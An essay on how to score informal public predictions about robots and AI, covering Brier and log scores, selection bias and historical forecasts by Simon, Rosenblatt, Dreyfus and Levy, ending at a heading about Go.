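# The Track Record of Informal Public Predictions About Robots and AI

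## What makes a prediction about robots or AI possible to score?

People have been publicly forecasting thinking machines and household robots since at least 1950. Some forecasts came from formal exercises with written questions and deadlines. Others were informal, made in articles, interviews, forum comments, poll answers or bets. Informal predictions have covered topics from floor-cleaning machines to human-level AI, which usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had collected from the literature. Only 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI.

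Many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can now ask who was right: the journalists, engineers, professors, company heads or online commenters. Deciding whether a predicted event happened, which forecasters call resolution, requires a rule that informal predictions seldom include.

### From a remark to a claim

Suppose a newspaper columnist wrote in 2010, "Robots will soon be doing our housework." Nobody could score this prediction, because "soon" sets no deadline, "housework" covers everything from ironing to unblocking a sink, and a generous reader might consider it fulfilled by one robot vacuum cleaner in one apartment.

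A prediction about robots or AI can be scored if it specifies an event, a threshold, a place and a date. For example, a columnist writing at the end of 2010 could predict that "by December 31, 2020, at least 10% of US households will own a robot that washes, dries and folds laundry without help." This prediction has a horizon, the time between making it and the date it names, of ten years. It needs a threshold because one such robot would barely change how people live, while ten million would change it a lot. It needs a place because the robots could be common in Tokyo and unknown in Ohio. People with opposing views could check the prediction against the same survey. If the columnist also gave a probability, such as 30%, a grader could give partial credit.

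The columnist never said 10%, so a hostile grader could pick 90% and a friendly one could settle for a single showroom. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) advises finding the most reasonable testable version of a claim, neither strengthened nor weakened, before judging whether it is true. Some claims need a lot of interpretation. One of the paper's examples is a prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, and a grader has to read the whole paper it comes from to learn what would count as one. By contrast, Armstrong and Sotala thought that no rewriting was needed for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, by 2029. That seems too generous, because the forecast as they quote it doesn't specify how long the conversation lasts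 or who judges it.

Dates can also be ambiguous. Armstrong had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date, and when a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint. These were his judgments alone, but he and Sotala published the data and invited readers to make their own.

Predictions that express likelihood in words are hard to score because people can mean very different odds by the same phrase. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls asking his colleagues on the board behind the estimate what odds they had in mind. Although they had worked on the sentence together, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. Kent's own was 65 to 35. He later drew up a table in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, but it only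 helps with writers who have agreed to use it, so it would be a mistake to read a percentage into a futurist's "may well".

### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of scored predictions that came true. When a forecaster gives probabilities, graders usually treat 50% or more as a "yes". Two other measures use the probabilities themselves. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The log score is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores as defined here.

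Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Karl, answer the same three questions about the coming year. The last column shows the answers of someone who knows nothing and writes 10% every time.

| | Happened? | Ruth | Karl | Always 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless bus line opens in the town | No | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Local supermarket removes its last cashier | No | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Computer program wins the national bridge title | Yes | 40% | 1% | 10% |
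| Hit rate | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Log score | | 0.50 | 1.57 | 0.84 |

Ruth's squared gaps are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.16. All three columns have the same hit rate because everyone leaned towards "no" on every question, but Ruth clearly had a better idea of what was coming. Karl did worse than the person who knew nothing. Although he was slightly more accurate on the two easy questions, he all but ruled out the event that happened.

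If Karl had written 0% for the bridge title, his Brier score would have gone from 0.33 to 0.34, but his log score would have become infinite. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) explains that this happens to any forecaster who gives no chance to something that then occurs. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that the log score generally reacts more strongly to low probabilities, while the Brier score varies more smoothly across the range. Which score to prefer depends on how bad it is to rule out something that then happens.

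The Brier and log scores both reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If Ruth correctly believes that an event has a 30% chance, writing 30% gives her an expected Brier score of 0.21, while writing 0% gives her 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed his score for weather forecasters with this in mind, and wrote that anyone who hopes to beat it with unjustified certainties "is fooling nobody but himself". The hit rate offers no such incentive, because a correct forecast gets the same credit at 51% as at 99%. Informal predictions can often be scored only by hit rate, because the predictor gave no number.

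A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen, and likewise at other confidence levels. Measuring this takes many predictions, and few public predictors have made a hundred that can be scored. Even over a hundred predictions, true rates of 70% and 60% differ by only ten events, and luck alone typically moves the count by about five in either direction.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing nothing. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, but her forecast is clearly more useful, and it gets a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where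 lower is better).

None of these numbers means much alone. A forecaster can earn an excellent Brier score by answering only questions whose answers are nearly certain, so scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. The remedy is a baseline forecast, a mechanical rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues", applied to the same questions. Brier did this in 1950 with ten forecasts of rain. It rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, and a flat 30% on every occasion would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double the modern ones.)

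Baselines are harder to beat than they look. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments). By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Individual participants failed to beat either "no change" or simple extrapolation of the trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

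### "Will", "not yet" and "never"

Most events in forecasting questions do not happen by the deadline. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, mostly in politics, law and economics. The answer was "yes" to 436 and "no" to 1,058. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about 30% of yes-or-no questions end in "yes". Someone who answered "no" to every question without reading it would therefore be right about 70% of the time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that for tenfold spikes in armed conflict, which are rare, a forecast of 0% every time was close to the best possible.

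A skeptic could have safely predicted "There will be no robot butlers next year" every year for a century, and being right would have shown little insight. Saying "not yet" deserves more credit when the horizon is long, or when well-informed people at the time expected the opposite. The same hit rate can therefore mean quite different things for someone who predicts that things will happen and someone who predicts that they won't.

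A prediction that robots will do something by 2040 can come true tomorrow but cannot fail until 2040, and the reverse is true of a prediction that they won't. Anyone who scores such predictions in 2026, counting only those already resolved, will therefore find that all the positive ones came true and all the negative ones failed. Paleka and colleagues found a similar problem in published tests of AI forecasters. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset were included only because the event had happened early, so anyone who knew the selection rule could work out the answer.

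A prediction that something will "never" happen has no deadline. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said of the 247, a plane that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." One bigger plane was enough to refute this. If nobody had built one, there would still be no date on which to score the prediction as true. A prediction that something will happen "someday" can be confirmed if the event occurs, but it can never be refuted.

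### Passing a test and being in use

A prediction about robots or AI can be about capability, meaning what a system can do in a test or demonstration, or deployment, meaning its use at scale in ordinary life or work. Suppose that in 2019 a university laboratory built a robot that washed, dried and folded a hundred loads of laundry in a row, but it cost as much as a house and nobody sold it. The capability claim "By 2020 robots will be able to do the laundry" would be true, but the deployment claim "By 2020 robots will be doing our laundry" would be false.

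The Forecasting Research Institute records that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. That result settles a bet on whether AI would do so by 2026, but it doesn't show how many mathematicians had AI doing their work by then.

People often disagree about whether an old prediction came true because one side is judging capability and the other deployment. Defenders cite a successful demonstration, critics cite the absence of robots in kitchens, and both have their facts right. The wording usually shows which kind of prediction was made. "Can" and "will be able to" describe capability, while "common", "everyday" and "replace" describe deployment. One success may be enough to confirm a capability, but confirming deployment requires a count of machines, users or jobs.

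### How a collection goes wrong

Even if every prediction is scored correctly, the overall hit rate can mislead because it depends on which predictions someone chose to collect. Archives of failed predictions are useless for estimating a hit rate because they leave out predictions that were roughly right.

Other omissions are harder to notice. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, describes a bet on the statement that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet against it and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet for it. The people who compiled an early dataset logged a prediction for Kurzweil but not for Kapor, although both men had committed themselves equally. They also recorded only the "within 70 years" answers from a survey that also offered "much later" and "never". AI Impacts suspects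 that people who expect AI soon are more likely to write about it, and estimates that effects like these make published dates less than a decade earlier than survey dates. Its companion page, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, argues that experts' predictions are also skewed earlier, by roughly decades, because optimists are the ones who join the field. Both figures are rough.

A futurist who gives the same forecast in twelve interviews has made one prediction, and counting it twelve times lets one lucky or unlucky guess dominate their record. Different predictions can also depend on the same assumption. If someone's forecasts for household robots, driverless trucks and automatic surgeons all assume that machine vision will soon work, they will tend to succeed or fail together.

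Hindsight also distorts scoring. Once people know how things turned out, the outcome looks obvious and the old forecast looks sillier or wiser than it was. Because predictors also misremember having been right, Armstrong and colleagues go by the original wording and ignore later clarifications. They also warn of the halo effect, in which a grader's opinion of the predictor affects the grade. They advise hiding the predictor's name or, if that isn't possible, imagining that the prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

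Graders can keep the outcome from influencing how they read a claim by settling what it means before they look up what happened. This doesn't remove all disagreement. When Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents resolve their carefully worded questions, the agents failed to agree on 131 of the 1,499, and Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. Loosely worded predictions do no better. Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 could not reach a classification in 11% of their assessments, and disagreement between graders of futurists' predictions goes well beyond that.

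### The marking rule

Every prediction from here on gets one of five marks, as things stood in December 2026.

- True: the event happened by the deadline, or in the year, that the predictor named. A claim that something would not happen by a certain date is true if the date passed without it.
- Late: the event happened, but after the date. The delay in years goes beside the mark.
- Early: the predictor named a particular year and the event came before it. A claim of "by 2030" that comes off in 2025 is simply true.
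- False: the date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, or something has happened that the predictor ruled out.
- Unscorable: the claim has no usable date or no single reasonable reading, or the evidence is missing. An unrefuted "never" belongs here.

A prediction that something will happen "within twenty years" has a deadline twenty years after publication. Armstrong and colleagues allowed Kurzweil two years' grace on his ten-year forecasts. The scoring here has no grace period, because the length of the delay shows how close a missed prediction came. A prediction whose wording fits both capability and deployment gets a separate score for each, and a prediction that one person repeats counts once.

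Only claims judged "true" count as hits in a hit rate. The rate excludes unscorable claims and claims whose dates are still ahead, even if the event has already happened, because unfulfilled claims with the same dates have had no chance to fail. A robot promised for 2000 that still doesn't exist is at least 26 years late, so averaging delays over only the machines that were eventually built would understate how late predictions were. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) examines this problem for floods and strong winds. It shows that when some events have yet to occur by the cutoff, there is no sound way to score a forecast of the average arrival time, but there is one for a forecast of the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

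## Did the robots and thinking machines promised in the popular press arrive on time?

Nearly all the well-known promises of thinking machines and robot servants made from 1950 to 2000 did not come true by the predicted dates. Scientists made most of these promises, some speaking only to colleagues, and journalists made few. The public heard the scientists' promises through retellings that often changed the year, the wording or the speaker.

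### Ten years to a chess champion

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, gave a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI, and they published it in a journal as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). *1957* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes their four predictions for the next ten years: a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition"; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "of qualitative statements".

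The blog post cuts that last prediction short. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a book chapter on Simon, quote the full sentence, which continues "about the characteristics of computer programs". Without those words, the prediction seems almost certain to come true, because any theory expressed in words is a qualitative statement.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Simon and Newell's prediction, published in 1958, had allowed 10 years for a computer to become champion. It took 39, so the prediction was 29 years late and off by a factor of 3.9. Counting from the speech instead gives 40 years and a factor of 4, which is the figure Simon gave, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. The entry misstates the target as beating "a grand master". A program did that in tournament play in 1988, so the misquoted prediction would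 be off by a factor of about 3.

Crocker (1997) disputed the 1997 date in reply to *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post that looked back at the four claims that year. Crocker argued that Deep Blue would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship, because its makers had tuned it to beat one man. The most reasonable reading of Simon's prediction is that a computer would play well enough to win the championship, which makes the prediction late, and Crocker's objection would add only a few years to the delay. Read literally, the prediction arguably falls under Simon's escape clause, since no computer has held the title and the official championship doesn't admit them.

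The other three predictions did no better. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that counts, the theorem prediction came true 28 years late. But people had posed the problem, and on a strict reading of "discover" and "important", the prediction wasn't met until the AI systems of the 2020s. The music prediction can't be scored because it doesn't specify which critics, or how many, had to approve. Simon told his audience that one "competent judge" already found a computer's compositions interesting. The psychology prediction is false, since psychologists still state most of their theories in ordinary words and statistics.

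Simon and Newell were extrapolating from very little. They could point to a program that found proofs in logic, another that played a fair game of checkers, and several that played rudimentary chess. Simon himself warned that successful examples were still very few. When a professor asked him for a citation four decades later, Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, advised him to read the whole article to see why he and Newell had made the predictions.

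The predicted date for a computer chess champion mattered even to people who didn't care about chess. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their originals for the funder Open Philanthropy. According to a history of the field he quotes, young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that a great chess program would reveal the core of human intellect. A reader who shared that belief would have taken a prediction of a chess champion in ten years to mean that a general thinking machine was also roughly ten years away. But Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess when it finally won.

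### The perceptron in the newspapers

In 1958 the *New York Times* ran a brief story, deep inside the paper, about the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images. According to The Conversation's *We've been here before*, the newspaper cited the US Navy, which was funding the work, as saying the perceptron would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". This is the usual example of press hype about AI, but it can't be scored because the quoted sentence doesn't give a date by which such machines would arrive.

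At least one of the promises in the press came from a researcher. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the perceptron, as saying at the time that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence.

Rosenblatt's own article that summer, in the magazine of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, was more careful about applications (Rosenblatt, 1958). He began by predicting that a machine would soon recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control", and he expected a working model within a year. He thought a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. Machine translation of speech was a stage further off, and automatic pilots were further off still. He expected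 no practical applications soon and left open whether the next stage would take two years or ten.

The encyclopedia article *Frank Rosenblatt* dates the hardware, the Mark I, to 1960, which makes the working model about a year late. Calling it only a year late is generous, because Rosenblatt had promised a model that would form its own categories without a trainer. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher projects faces for the machine to classify as men or women. When it classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman, the researcher corrects it with a switch labeled "wrong".

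Rosenblatt's longer-range predictions have held up well. In the late 1980s a team at Bell Labs trained neural networks, the perceptron's descendants, to read handwriting for the Postal Service, and software now translates speech. The predictions get no credit under the marking rule because they had no dates. Still, someone who read Rosenblatt's article in 1958 would have had a fair idea of what such machines would eventually do, but almost no idea when they would do it.

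### Machines with human abilities

The mathematician Alan Turing made an early forecast about machines matching people in all areas. According to Armstrong and colleagues' summary, he estimated in 1950 that a machine would pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000. Language models did this in the 2020s, more than twenty years late.

Simon made the most quoted forecast of this kind, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, probably because Simon reprinted the essay in a book that year. Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also found that Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical environments, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact with customers. Muehlhauser therefore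 doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI.

The context helps Simon less than that suggests. Comparative advantage determines whether a person or a machine does a job that both can do, so it limits his prediction about how machines would be used but not his claim about what they would be able to do. No machine in 1980 could do all the work a person could, and none can in 2026.

In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems in science in 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpassed every human intellectual activity, before the century ended. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his central date had slipped by sixteen. The 1965 prediction at least admitted doubt. If he meant 55%, its Brier score is 0.30,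 whereas a prediction made with certainty would have scored 1, the worst possible.

The least accurate prediction may never have been made. On November 20, 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called the quotation made up in an interview published in 1997.

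There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely navigate a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, said Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. Minsky's recollection of his own views is less certain. He remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing this is from 1981.

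The claim that *Life* printed is false, but it cannot be scored as a prediction by Minsky. The Conversation nevertheless repeats it as his, although it could have used a claim that he certainly wrote. In 1967 he predicted that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is thirty years, this was far from true in 1997, though one could argue that it had come true by 2026.

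Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as confident in 1988 that growth in computing would bring "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010". The wording may be unreliable, because the same archive dates Simon's claim to 1965 and prints the *Life* quotation without mentioning Minsky's denial. Moravec's reasoning is better documented. Muehlhauser notes that he estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computers until it reached that level. Computing power kept growing, but in 2010 nobody knew how to turn it into humanlike abilities.

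### Letters to the year 2000

BusinessTech's *This is what kids of today think the world will be like* says that many futurists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries expected robot servants for everyone by the 2000s, but it quotes none of them, so it offers no specific prediction to check. A 1978 article reported McCarthy as saying that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away", a range so wide that the prediction can't be proved wrong until 2478.

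On July 4, 1976, a Texas newspaper printed letters from fourth graders to the people of 2000. In Gizmodo's *Letters by 4th Graders to the Year 2000 (1976)*, Laurie Smith expected robots to do the housework "for the mothers", and R. C. Brown expected children to have their lessons at home on television.

The Herald-Star of Steubenville, Ohio, published a similar collection on February 26, 1977. One ten-year-old, Marty Bohen, predicted a robot teacher, a robot maid, an entirely robotic workforce and "a pocket computer that has everything you can name". These details come from Smithsonian magazine's *A New Great Depression and Ladies on the Moon*. Novak (2026), in *Kids of 2026 Make Futuristic Predictions*, calls the child Mary and gives the year as 1976, but the Smithsonian reprint is the safer source because it gives the newspaper's exact date.

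The robot maid and teacher had not arrived by 2000. Robot vacuum cleaners have sold well since, but ordinary homes still don't have machines that do general housework. CASTAC (2026), an anthropology blog, describes a rural school district in New York State that planned to bring a humanoid robot called Sally into classrooms this fall. State officials, teachers and residents objected, even though Sally was supposed to support science and mathematics teachers, not replace them.

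The pocket computer prediction came true, but about seven years late by the marking rule. The handheld computers of 2000 mostly stored calendars and addresses, and the modern smartphone dates from around 2007. It was still a much better forecast than most adults were making about robots. Another letter on the same page did better on timing. Mike Metzger, aged ten and three-quarters, thought that families would have computers to educate students, and by 2000 about half of US households owned a computer. He also concluded, wrongly, that children would no longer have to go to school.

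In 1996 Christopher Janitz, a nine-year-old in New Jersey, wrote a school letter predicting life in 2016, which was reprinted in Gizmodo's *This Kid Predicted What the Year 2016 Would Be Like*. He was wrong about robot police officers and floating cars. His prediction of "robo-cashiers" was right if supermarket self-checkouts count.

In September 2026, the *New York Times* again asked a handful of ten-year-olds for predictions, this time about 2050. Novak compares their answers with those from the 1970s, and the subjects are much the same: robot servants, artificial limbs, homes under the sea, unemployment and a third world war. Amani Green of Denver said that "higher-class citizens will start owning robot butlers" and that companies would use AI instead of human workers, causing a job shortage. We may not be able to score her predictions until 2050, but the one about butlers is easier to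 fulfill than Bohen's 1977 prediction that "we" would all have a robot maid, because a few thousand rich households would be enough.

### How late were they?

Where a claim hasn't come true, the number of years in the table is how overdue it was in December 2026.

| Claim | Made | Due | Happened | Mark and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine passes 30% of Turing tests (Turing) | 1950 | 2000 | 2020s | Late, over 20 years |
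| Working perceptron (Rosenblatt) | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | Late, 1 year |
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | 1968 | 1997 | Late, 29 years |
| Computer proves important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | 1968 | 1996 at the earliest | Late, at least 28 years |
| Most psychological theories are about programs (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | 1968 | No | False, 58 years |
| Machines can do any human work (Simon) | 1960 | 1980 | No | False, 46 years |
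| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | 1965 | 2000 | No | False, 26 years |
| Few compartments of intellect beyond machines (Minsky) | 1967 | about 1997 | 2020s, arguably | Late, over 20 years |
| Average human intelligence (*Life*, disputed quotation) | 1970 | 1978 | No | False, 48 years |
| Robot maid and robot teacher (Bohen) | 1977 | 2000 | No | False, 26 years |
| Pocket computer with everything (Bohen) | 1977 | 2000 | about 2007 | Late, about 7 years |
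| Families have computers to teach children (Metzger) | 1977 | 2000 | By 2000 | True |
| Computers with humanlike abilities (Moravec) | 1988 | 2010 | 2020s, arguably | Late, over 10 years |

The ratio of actual to predicted time varied widely. It was 3.9 for chess, about 2 for the perceptron, which took two years instead of one, and 1.3 for the pocket computer, which took 30 years instead of 23. The chess ratio is therefore unreliable for adjusting other forecasts. Applied to Simon's twenty years, for example, it would give 78 and put machines that can do any human work in 2038.

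Some of the difference is arithmetic. By 2026, a fifty-year forecast from 1950 cannot have a ratio above about 1.5, because only 76 years have passed, whereas a ten-year forecast from 1958 could have reached 6.8. Short-range forecasts will therefore look worse than long-range ones even if the forecasters had equally good judgment.

### Did the press overpromise?

Nine of the thirteen claims in the table came from researchers and three from children. Only the *Life* quotation may have been a journalist's invention. The *Life* article deserves its bad reputation, and the *Times* did pass on the Navy's expectations about the perceptron. But a newspaper that simply reported what eminent scientists believed would also have misled its readers.

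Readers would also have struggled to know whom to distrust, because the people who knew most about the machines were also the most excited about them. Armstrong and colleagues studied the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They judged its predictions wildly inaccurate, but thought those predictions would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time.

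Some journalists were more cautious than the industry they covered. In 1982 a *Fortune* writer asked whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough and concluded that computer thought would need many more years of work to rise above "the idiot level". In 1984 he wrote about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. He expected that programs which routinely outperformed human experts would be much rarer than "the hoopla suggests". This was a good forecast. One expert system was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, but The Conversation dates the industry's slump to 1987, when such programs were failing because they couldn't handle unfamiliar information.

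Researchers also disagreed among themselves. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable and, like AI Impacts, suspects that doubters were less likely to write one down. So the usual lesson should be narrowed to say that the press gave most of its attention to researchers willing to name a date, who were mostly optimists.

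### What archives of failures leave out

Only one of the thirteen claims in the table was a hit, but these claims are famous largely because they failed. The archives that keep them in circulation openly select for failure. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* gives its selection criterion in its title. *Boys Who Cried AI* lists 34 predictions, treats 14 as still open, and gives a reason why each of the 20 closed ones was incorrect.

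If the archive left out five comparable predictions that came true, the real hit rate was 5 out of 25, or 20%, and if it left out twenty, the rate was 50%. The archive also set some of the deadlines itself. For example, it gave a 2021 deadline to a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said only "now or in the near future".

Collections that aren't looking for failures can be lopsided too. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection had only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them Moravec's. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) also found it hard to learn much from formal forecasting exercises, partly because so many of their forecasts were too imprecise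 to judge.

It is fairer to score every prediction in a document printed before anyone knew the outcome. The Steubenville newspaper page comes close, but Smithsonian magazine reprinted only twelve of its letters and presumably chose the entertaining ones. Those letters contain about nine scorable claims about robots, computers and push-button machines in 2000. One was true, one came true late, and seven were false, including a prediction of an instant living room.

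## What happened to claims that machines would not do something?

Of fifteen claims that machines would not do something, six came true, compared with one of the thirteen promises of thinking machines. The skeptics should have done even better, because most predicted events don't happen by the deadline. But several of the best-known skeptics set no deadline, or one so distant that their claims could be proved false decades later.

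### What Dreyfus predicted

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lost a chess game to a computer, but he never quite made the claim people usually remember him for, that computers would never play good chess. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's program in 1960. Both remarks described existing programs and were also a dig at Simon, whose promised chess champion was due in two years.

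In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, in a game that the AI researcher Seymour Papert had arranged. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by "Nor Can Dreyfus". When a newsletter reprinted the game beside his "amateur chess" remark, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. The game was weak evidence of the program's ability because Dreyfus was a poor player. He called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes him as simply a beginner.

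Dreyfus's claim about chess was exaggerated as people retold it. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, found a journalist reporting in 1997 that Dreyfus had "bluntly asserted" that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. They also checked Dreyfus's own account. The day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he said on television that he had held from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. His account is about half right. The 1965 report says that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which covers chess, but a table in the same report lists chess and Go as "uncomputable games".

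His real forecast is in the report's classification of intelligent activities. He wrote that digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal problems such as checkers. Chess and Go, he thought, were "amenable to only a small extent", and translating ordinary language and recognizing distorted patterns were "totally intractable". Significant progress on these would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". The forecast was wrong, because Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, was a digital computer, and digital computers now translate and recognize faces.

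Papert saw a problem with the word "significant" as early as 1968. If Greenblatt's program didn't count as significant because it wasn't a world champion, Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and researchers content with ordinary competence could ignore him. If it did count, his method of finding the limits of computers had already failed.

Dreyfus was much more accurate about methods. He doubted that anyone could produce intelligence by writing down facts and rules, which was how most researchers were then trying to do it. In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he called that approach a dead end, though he granted that nobody had proved it impossible. He also welcomed neural networks because they learn from examples. Armstrong and colleagues call his work "very prescient". That description fits his criticism of rules but overstates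 the accuracy of his forecast about digital computers, because neural networks run on them.

Martin and Williams also identify gaps in his argument about chess. He argued that a computer couldn't work through every line of play and that experts couldn't put their judgment into rules of thumb for it to follow, but he gave no general argument against a mathematical shortcut. Deep Blue had another resource, a store of 700,000 grandmaster games, which let it use the experts' judgment without anyone having to explain it.

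### Bets on chess

The claim that people attribute to Dreyfus is closer to one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He speculated that any program that good would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He gave no date. Deep Blue, which did not have general intelligence, refuted him 18 years later.

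David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, had been more careful. According to Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*, he played a friendly game in 1968 with John McCarthy, who then remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls that this was more than half his annual salary and that another AI researcher, Donald Michie, also took the bet. In Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he says that no program was good enough for a worthwhile formal match until 1977. In Toronto in August 1978, he beat the best program.

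Levy then made a second bet, for five more years, and won that too, beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him in all four games of a match. A bet in 1968 that no program would ever beat him would have lost after 21 years.

He also correctly predicted the next milestone, writing in an article from the 1980s that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997. Others did worse with less time to go. A panel of experts at a computing conference in 1984 couldn't agree whether it would ever happen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1996 Kasparov said that no computer would do it until at least 2010, or "maybe never", as Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007) records. That same year the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his AI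 class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. The win came a year later, and McDermott (1997) admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he was wrong.

### A hundred years for Go

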